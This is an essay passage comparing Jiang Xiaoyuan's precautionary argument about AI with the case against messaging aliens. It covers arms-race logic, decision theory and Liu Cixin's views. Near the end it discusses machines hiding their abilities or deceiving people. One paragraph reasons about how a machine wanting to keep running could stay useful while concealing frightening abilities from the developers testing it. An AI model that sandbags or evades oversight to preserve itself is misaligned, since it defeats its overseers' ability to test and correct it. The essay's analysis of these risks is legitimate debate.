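According to one of Wei's slides, the law had no way to assign guilt when a driverless car caused an accident. Jiang asked Wei what he thought he could do about the harm, having seen it. Jiang then brought up the Chinese phrase "raise a tiger", which means to nurture something that will later turn on you.

Wei said that researchers still had only a shallow understanding of such harms, so they would keep pushing the technology forward. He gave the example of a car whose camera can mistake other red and green objects for traffic lights. To fix this, a designer might put the state of every light on a website for the car to look up. Anyone who hacked the site could then cause a crash, but the designer will still want to try the approach because it is new to them.

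Jiang replied that people always say the tiger is still small and a long way from eating anyone. He asked whether it wouldn't make more sense to think through the danger before deciding whether to raise the tiger. Wei answered that while a risk is small or still controllable, researchers think mostly about whether something is challenging and feasible.

This is a candid and probably accurate description of researchers, but it is what Jiang was complaining about. A better defence of waiting comes from Liang Zheng, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, whom *Wenhui Daily* (2023) interviewed about the Collingridge dilemma. Before a technology exists, regulators can't foresee its effects, and once it is established, it is often too late or too expensive to change. Liang said that humanity has repeatedly escaped this dilemma by adjusting as it went. Cars had brakes before they went on mass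 sale, and manufacturers were still adding airbags a century later. Jiang could answer that car crashes leave survivors who can design airbags, while an AI disaster might not leave any. Liang conceded that AI was moving unusually fast.

In 2017, Wei had reasons to think that AI was still a tiny tiger. His lecture went through decades of missed forecasts, including Turing's expectation that machines would pass his test by 2000. He also said that a computer would certainly break down if given, in ordinary words, an old school puzzle that asks how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a cage with 10 heads and 30 legs. The answer is five of each, and chatbots now solve the puzzle easily.

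The argument about size continues among people who build AI. Phoenix Technology's *图灵奖得主重磅发言* (2026) ("A Turing Award Winner's Weighty Speech") reports that Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that current AI was "relatively weak and unreliable", though also very useful. The next speaker, Yin Qi, chair of the AI company StepFun, said that AI had gone from tasks lasting a few seconds to working alone for tens of hours.

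A system that can work alone for tens of hours may still make serious mistakes, and it has more time to do damage before anybody checks. Wei's reply depended on the risk being small, but that judgement soon goes out of date when machines improve as much as Yin described.

The ability to do longer tasks does not make a machine hostile, and a powerful AI under good control may be safer than a weaker one without it. But confidence in that control is limited too. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told reporters in June 2026 that self-improving AI is "feasible but not controllable", according to Zhidongxi's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) ("A 70-Minute Conversation with Huang Tiejun"). He also opposed exaggerating the danger, and expected that humans and AI might coexist rationally. Still, his assessment makes it harder to argue, as Wei did, that the risk is small or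 still controllable.

### If others build it anyway

At the forum, Yu said that an AI that wiped out humanity would violate the highest principle, that of existence. Lin replied that this wasn't certain, and gave a 50 percent chance that humans would destroy the machines and a 50 percent chance that the machines would destroy humans. Jiang asked why people should develop them at all, then. He said that science was a double-edged sword whose harmful edge was growing, and that people had to prevent some technologies from being developed in the first place.

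Lin replied that if China stopped, American and British scientists would advance quickly, and China would again be backward and beaten by others, as it was a century ago, or be wiped out. He added that fearing science does not help a nation survive, and that the people who use a technology are to blame for any harm it causes.

Lin's 50 percent was an offhand remark, but taken seriously it complicates his reply, because machines that destroyed humanity would destroy the winner of the race as well. Suppose the chance of that is p if a country stays out of the race and q if it joins. Call the loss from extinction D and the loss from falling behind B, and assume that joining avoids B. Staying out is then better if

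(q − p) × D > (1 − p) × B

Lin in effect assumed that q equals p, meaning that one country's restraint does not change the risk of extinction, so joining is always the better choice. But if p is one half and extinction is ten times as bad as being dominated, restraint is better once joining adds more than five percentage points to the risk. These numbers are only illustrative, but the choice depends heavily on whether a major country speeds up the others by racing, or could slow them down by holding back.

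Jiang conceded, of developing artificial intelligence, that "if we don't do it, others will." He recalled that Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to act because Nazi Germany was studying the atomic bomb, and that late in life Einstein had signed a manifesto against nuclear weapons. Jiang thought Einstein knew the bomb was evil in itself and had supported it because he had no choice.

He then mentioned his new book, *今天让科学做什么？* ("What Should We Have Science Do Today?"), which sorts science and technology into four types. At the forum he named two of them, controversial work that is unnecessary and controversial work that is unavoidable for now. He put AI in the second and did not say where contact with aliens might belong. Since the Americans were keenest on military AI, he said, China should develop its own in the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite", the programme through which the country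 built nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite.

This is a large concession from someone who wanted to stop dangerous technologies at the source. It fits the rest of his case best if "for now" means that a country builds the weapon reluctantly, because it has to, and supports a ban when one becomes possible. This reading is inferred from the Einstein example. It is also consistent with his advice on factory robots, because no foreign military threat forces a local government to subsidise them.

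Others reject the premise that the race can't be stopped. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told *The Economist* that AI may well become cleverer than us within ten years, but that this is not inevitable. He said those driving the AI revolution lighten their own responsibility by calling it inevitable. 数智奔流 (2026) published a Chinese account of the interview, *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧* ("Harari: Humans Needn't Beat AI, but Knowing Where to Go Takes Wisdom"). In Shanghai in July 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell also hoped for less of an "arms race mentality" (Jin, 2025, *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First*).

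Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports that scientists at the same conference drew up the Shanghai Consensus, which asks governments and researchers to keep AI under human control. According to an essay from Tsinghua CISS (2025), a security research centre in Beijing, experts usually identify shared risks and sign declarations, but fierce competition resumes as soon as the panels end. That pattern supports Lin's prediction so far, though a prediction tends to fulfil itself when everyone acts on it.

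Some proposals fall between banning AI and racing to develop it. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, argue in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的"可能"与"应当"* (roughly, "What AI Could Become and What It Should, Seen from the Culture of Science") that people should not do everything that technology makes possible. They propose assessing a project before deciding on it, then adjusting the rules and reviewing the results in stages. Wei suggested a single fixed limit, with researchers stopping once their simulations reached human consciousness. He said countries could legislate on AI as they had on cloning. Lin disagreed within minutes. He thought conscious robots would be a very important direction for research and that every country was bound to put substantial resources into it.

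## How far the two arguments are the same

Jiang is not known to have connected extraterrestrials with AI himself. He had an opportunity at the 2017 forum, which closed a lecture series on four "unknown territories", including outer space, but he did not mention aliens in the discussion that *Wenhui Daily* printed. He was known for ranking biotechnology beside AI as a danger. The parallel between his two arguments is therefore a reconstruction, and nothing shows that one view led him to the other.

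Jiang treats the two dangers as separate, and only his reasoning about them is similar. Turchin (2010) joined the two subjects in *Is SETI Downloading an AI an X-Risk?*, arguing that listening for signals is much more dangerous than sending them, because a search might pick up the design for a computer and a program to run on it. The program would be an alien AI, which would then use the Earth to send out more copies of itself. But somebody would first have to build the computer and run the program, so people would have a chance to stop.

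### Five points of comparison

In both arguments people face a party stronger than themselves, and they don't know what it wants. Nobody has any evidence about the aims of aliens, whereas researchers have plenty of evidence about AI but struggle to interpret it. In a September 2026 essay, summarised in Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm"), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that people grow modern AI more than they design it. Engineers set up a network and train it on enormous amounts of data, but they can't read the result line by line as they can ordinary code. He admitted that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring such a mind or aligning it with the aims people intend. Still, people can test an AI and retrain it, which they can't do with a distant civilization.

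Both arguments also involve irreversible harm, but it arises differently. Nobody can recall a radio message, so the irreversible act comes first and any harm follows much later. A company can withdraw an AI model, at least at first, but the worry is that this becomes harder with time. Liu Cixin described the process on a panel in March 2026, which *Science Writing Review* printed as *现实的引力与想象的边界* ("The Pull of Reality and the Limits of Imagination"). He said people start by giving AI repetitive work and go on to hand over important decisions, which he called a road of no return. The AI might give the power back if asked, but by then people might not want it and would no longer know how to use it.

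Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, told the same panel how this could happen with software. AI would write more code than people can read, so they would let it check and maintain the code too, until they lost the ability to write any. This harm doesn't require a hostile machine, so it is more plausible than the rebellion Jiang imagined, and it leaves people more time to change course.

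The arguments differ most over whether we can learn by trial and error. Nobody can practise contact, because an answer from even a nearby star takes decades and one hostile answer might leave no survivors. Nautilus reports a suggestion that aliens may be silent because they fear something we are too primitive to notice. If so, other civilizations have already learned of the danger for us, but the silence could also mean that the galaxy is empty.

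AI, by contrast, makes small mistakes every day, and its makers correct many of them. The astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan, who was on Liu's panel, trusted this process and said that people would solve the problems AI causes once they recognised them. Jiang's argument holds only if disaster comes without useful warning. His remark about machines failing the Turing test on purpose supports that possibility, because if machines can hide their abilities, a long record of harmless mistakes is weak evidence of what they will do next.

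A few people could decide for everyone whether to contact extraterrestrials. Centauri Dreams warns that individuals will eventually be able to send messages that once required a government. If 100 teams could transmit and each had an independent 1 percent chance of doing so (both numbers are invented), the chance of at least one transmitting would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, even though 99 of them would be expected to hold back. The most advanced AI takes so much money and computing power that far fewer organisations can build it, and governments know which ones they are.

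Yet the rules on replying to aliens are stricter than those on developing AI. Under the academy's declaration, nobody should answer a signal until there has been consultation through the United Nations, but companies have no comparable rule to follow before they train a more powerful AI.

Both arguments also call for prevention before the danger is visible. Jiang compared AI to a tiger and wanted people to think about it before raising it. NASA Watch quotes Werthimer, the Berkeley astronomer, comparing messaging aliens to "shouting in a forest before you know if there are tigers". In a scene from Liu's novel *The Dark Forest* that Phoenix Technology retells, humans with a huge space fleet meet a small, smooth alien probe shaped like a drop of water and don't recognise the danger until it attacks.

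Centauri Dreams compares the messaging debate with the one over recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different organisms. In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules while the hazards were still largely hypothetical. The rules set out how the research could continue, so Asilomar is a better precedent for early caution than for Jiang's proposal to stop some technologies at the source.

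### Why Jiang made an exception for AI

The extraterrestrials Werthimer compared to tigers may not exist, whereas people are already developing AI, the tiger in Jiang's comparison. That seems to make AI the more urgent worry, yet Jiang said his country had to develop it for now. The two cases differ in the consequences of holding back.

People would lose little by not sending messages to extraterrestrials, since a reply might never come and would take decades if it did. Giving up AI would mean losing whatever benefits it can bring to science, medicine and industry, and a country that gave it up alone might also become weaker than its rivals. States are not under the same pressure to send messages, because a government gains no advantage over its neighbours by sending one. If a signal were confirmed, however, states might compete to answer first.

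In the scheme of Jiang's book, sending messages to extraterrestrials would seem to belong with the controversial work that is unnecessary, though he does not put it there himself. He put AI with the work that is unavoidable for now, but an unavoidable technology can be just as dangerous. A rival's military AI gives China a reason to build its own without making either system safer.

The exception also changes whom the argument is meant to protect. The case against messaging concerns humanity, but when Jiang conceded that others would build AI if "we" did not, he was answering Lin's warning about what would happen to China. Falling behind could be as bad for one country as anything AI might do, especially if Lin was right that a backward country might be wiped out. It would be less bad for humanity, because other people would survive. If Chinese restraint would slow the race, Jiang was accepting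 a greater risk for everyone to protect his own country.

### What a one-in-a-million chance is worth

Jiang gave no probability for a disaster, so a great deal depends on how people should decide when they don't know it. An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that some civilization hears a message, a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is hostile if it does, and a 1 in 100 chance that a hostile listener could and would destroy us. Multiplied together, these give a one-in-a-million chance of losing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is

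8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives

The figure of 8,000 deaths is the average loss per message if people could take the same gamble many times. No single outcome involves 8,000 deaths, since the attack either happens or doesn't.

Someone who decides by expected losses will compare the 8,000 lives with what the message might achieve. If they believed it would save 10,000 lives on average, perhaps through medical knowledge, they would send it. Someone who follows the rule decision theorists call maximin will choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of sending is extinction and the worst result of silence is that life goes on as before, they will stay silent, even if the chance of disaster is one in a trillion and the expected loss is less than a hundredth of one life.

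Weighing the chances can also lead to caution. The figure of 8,000 leaves out everyone who would have been born later. If there would have been 100 times as many of them as people alive today (another invented number), the expected loss rises to about 800,000 lives, and the message no longer looks worth sending.

Jiang's remarks don't commit him to the worst-case rule. At the forum Yu said that scientists consider harmful results worthwhile as long as the gains exceed the losses. Jiang complained that the two edges of the sword were becoming increasingly unequal, which is also a claim about the size of gains and losses. He advised thinking the dangers through before deciding whether to raise the tiger, so the answer could still be yes. The novelist Brin argues similarly about aliens in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, where he bases his plea for patience on risk analysis.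 Stopping at the source sounds more like a worst-case rule, but Jiang wanted it only for some technologies.

### When doing nothing is also dangerous

The main objection to worst-case reasoning is that doing nothing has a worst case too. Just as friendly aliens might prevent a disaster, an AI might find the cure for a plague in time. If people could die out whether they act or not, the worst outcomes are equally bad and the rule gives no reason to prefer either choice. It gives a clear answer only when someone imagines that one choice could lead to extinction and the other could not, and people tend to imagine what they already fear. Baum and colleagues noticed this in the debate about contact, where many writers assume a single scenario based on their own hopes and fears.

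Two speakers on Liu's panel warned of the dangers of doing without AI. Zhou said that civilization might decline, because there had been no fundamental breakthrough in science for many years and people who rely on chemical energy can hardly leave the solar system. The investor Mi Lei said that people need AI to speed up research, because the solar system may be destroyed in a few billion years and humanity will die with it unless technology advances fast enough.

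The best reply is to compare the chances of an irreversible disaster on both sides, rather than only the worst cases, and to count delay as one of the options. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dangers other than AI give humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per century, and that AI would halve it. Ten years without AI would then add 1 in 20,000 to the risk, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction from AI by more than that. Mi's argument gives almost no reason to reject such a delay, because ten years is negligible compared with billions. A delay would still have victims, such as patients who die before AI finds a treatment, and their deaths are irreversible even though humanity survives.

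The case for delay is weaker for AI than for messaging. Waiting makes AI safer only if researchers use the time to learn how to control it, and a country that waits alone may fall behind its rivals.

### Jiang and Liu on what is worth saving

Around 2007, about when Liu was writing *The Dark Forest*, he and Jiang debated whether humanity is worth saving. The conversation is included in a volume of Liu's essays as "Why Are People Worth Saving? Liu Cixin versus Jiang Xiaoyuan", according to contents pages reproduced by Gorky, a Russian literary website. Liu described himself as a fanatical believer in technology and said he couldn't think of a problem that sufficiently advanced technology would fail to solve. Jiang called this scientism and said that science could never answer some questions, such as what life is for.

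Liu then asked Jiang to imagine that the two of them and the woman hosting their conversation were the last people alive, that they carried everything that remained of civilization, and that the men could survive only by eating her. Jiang said he wouldn't do it. Liu objected that Shakespeare, Einstein and Goethe would be lost forever. Jiang replied that eating her would mean losing their humanity, and that he would rather the three of them struggled on together.

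On Liu's terms, refusing meant the end of civilization, so someone who cared only about avoiding the worst case would have agreed with him. Jiang's refusal suggests that he cared about what people become as well as whether they survive. He raised the same concern about AI when he warned that people with implanted memories might no longer know who they were. The precautionary argument about extinction is therefore only part of his objection to AI, and the other part has no obvious counterpart in the case against contacting aliens.

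Liu's later statements also show more faith in technology than Jiang's. Shine's *Sci-fi author speaks of our shared destiny* quotes him as saying that "the biggest risk is hindering the development of science" and reports that he wanted no forbidden zones in research. That is hard to reconcile with stopping at the source. In April 2024 Liu told Global Times that he was a firm optimist about humanity's future. Jiang agreed at the forum that he was a technological pessimist.

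On the 2026 panel Liu was much less cheerful about AI. He said there seemed to be no good way to deal with the jobs it would replace, and that people could only adapt. Society might have to abandon the principle that those who don't work don't eat. If it failed to adapt, there could be unrest like that of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. If it succeeded, most people might sink into a comfortable life whose effect on their minds and culture was hard to imagine. Liu couldn't say which was more dangerous.

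Mi suggested that humans and machines would evolve together. Liu thought this idea might be a way for people to console themselves. He compared AI to an express train that would pass humanity in an instant and keep pulling away, so adding a small human part to it would hardly matter. Jiang also distrusted merging with machines, but the two men drew different conclusions. Liu did not propose stopping AI. He said that if he rewrote *The Wandering Earth*, in which people move the planet to escape the dying Sun, he would give them the option of uploading themselves into a small machine. Jiang might see that as another gentle way of being eliminated.

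A person can therefore fear contact, as Liu does, and expect to lose control of AI without accepting Jiang's remedy. Zhang Shuangnan feared neither. When Mi asked the panel for the most science-fictional event they could imagine, Zhang said it would be making contact with an alien civilization and holding a party together.

### Machines in the dark forest

Liu's novels have encouraged others to compare AI with aliens. In December 2026 Phoenix Technology carried an article by an investment firm under a headline about why AI increasingly resembles an "alien civilization". The comparison appears to be the firm's own, and the firm concedes that the alien devices in the trilogy are not AI in today's sense. In the interview behind the article, Liu said he would write more about AI if he were starting a science fiction novel now.

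The media theorist Bogna Konior makes a more exact comparison in her essay "Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence" (2023), which Wang (2024) summarises in *The Cosmos Flickers for You*. Konior argues that a truly intelligent machine would see that it is in its interest to deceive people or keep silent, whereas people usually judge AI by how well it talks and solves problems. She links this to the Cold War, when people, particularly in socialist states, came to associate intelligence with espionage and doublespeak. Wang adds a comic example from a Russian video series, in which a robot worker falls asleep as soon as the manager stops watching.

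Jiang's rebellious machines depend on a secret pact, while Konior's machine needs no plan or ally. It hides because being noticed is dangerous, as it is for a civilization in Liu's dark forest. Her version is easier to believe because a single machine can keep a secret more easily than a group can.

But silence is riskier for a machine than for a civilization. Developers discard or retrain models that perform badly, but they have no such control over a distant civilization that doesn't answer. A machine that wanted to keep running might therefore do better to be useful and hide only the abilities that would frighten people. It would also have to learn to hide them before anyone noticed, while its developers were testing it and keeping copies of earlier versions.

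The Chinese writer Zhang Xiaoyu also starts from the dark forest, but AI does not alarm him. These positions are consistent because much of Liu's logic depends on distance. Liu's civilizations have nothing in common and wait years for a reply, while AI learns from human writing and answers in seconds. People can still doubt what AI tells them, but they can check its answers against what it does. The technological explosion is the part of Liu's reasoning that applies most directly to AI, because a system that was weak when people tested it may have a much stronger successor within months.
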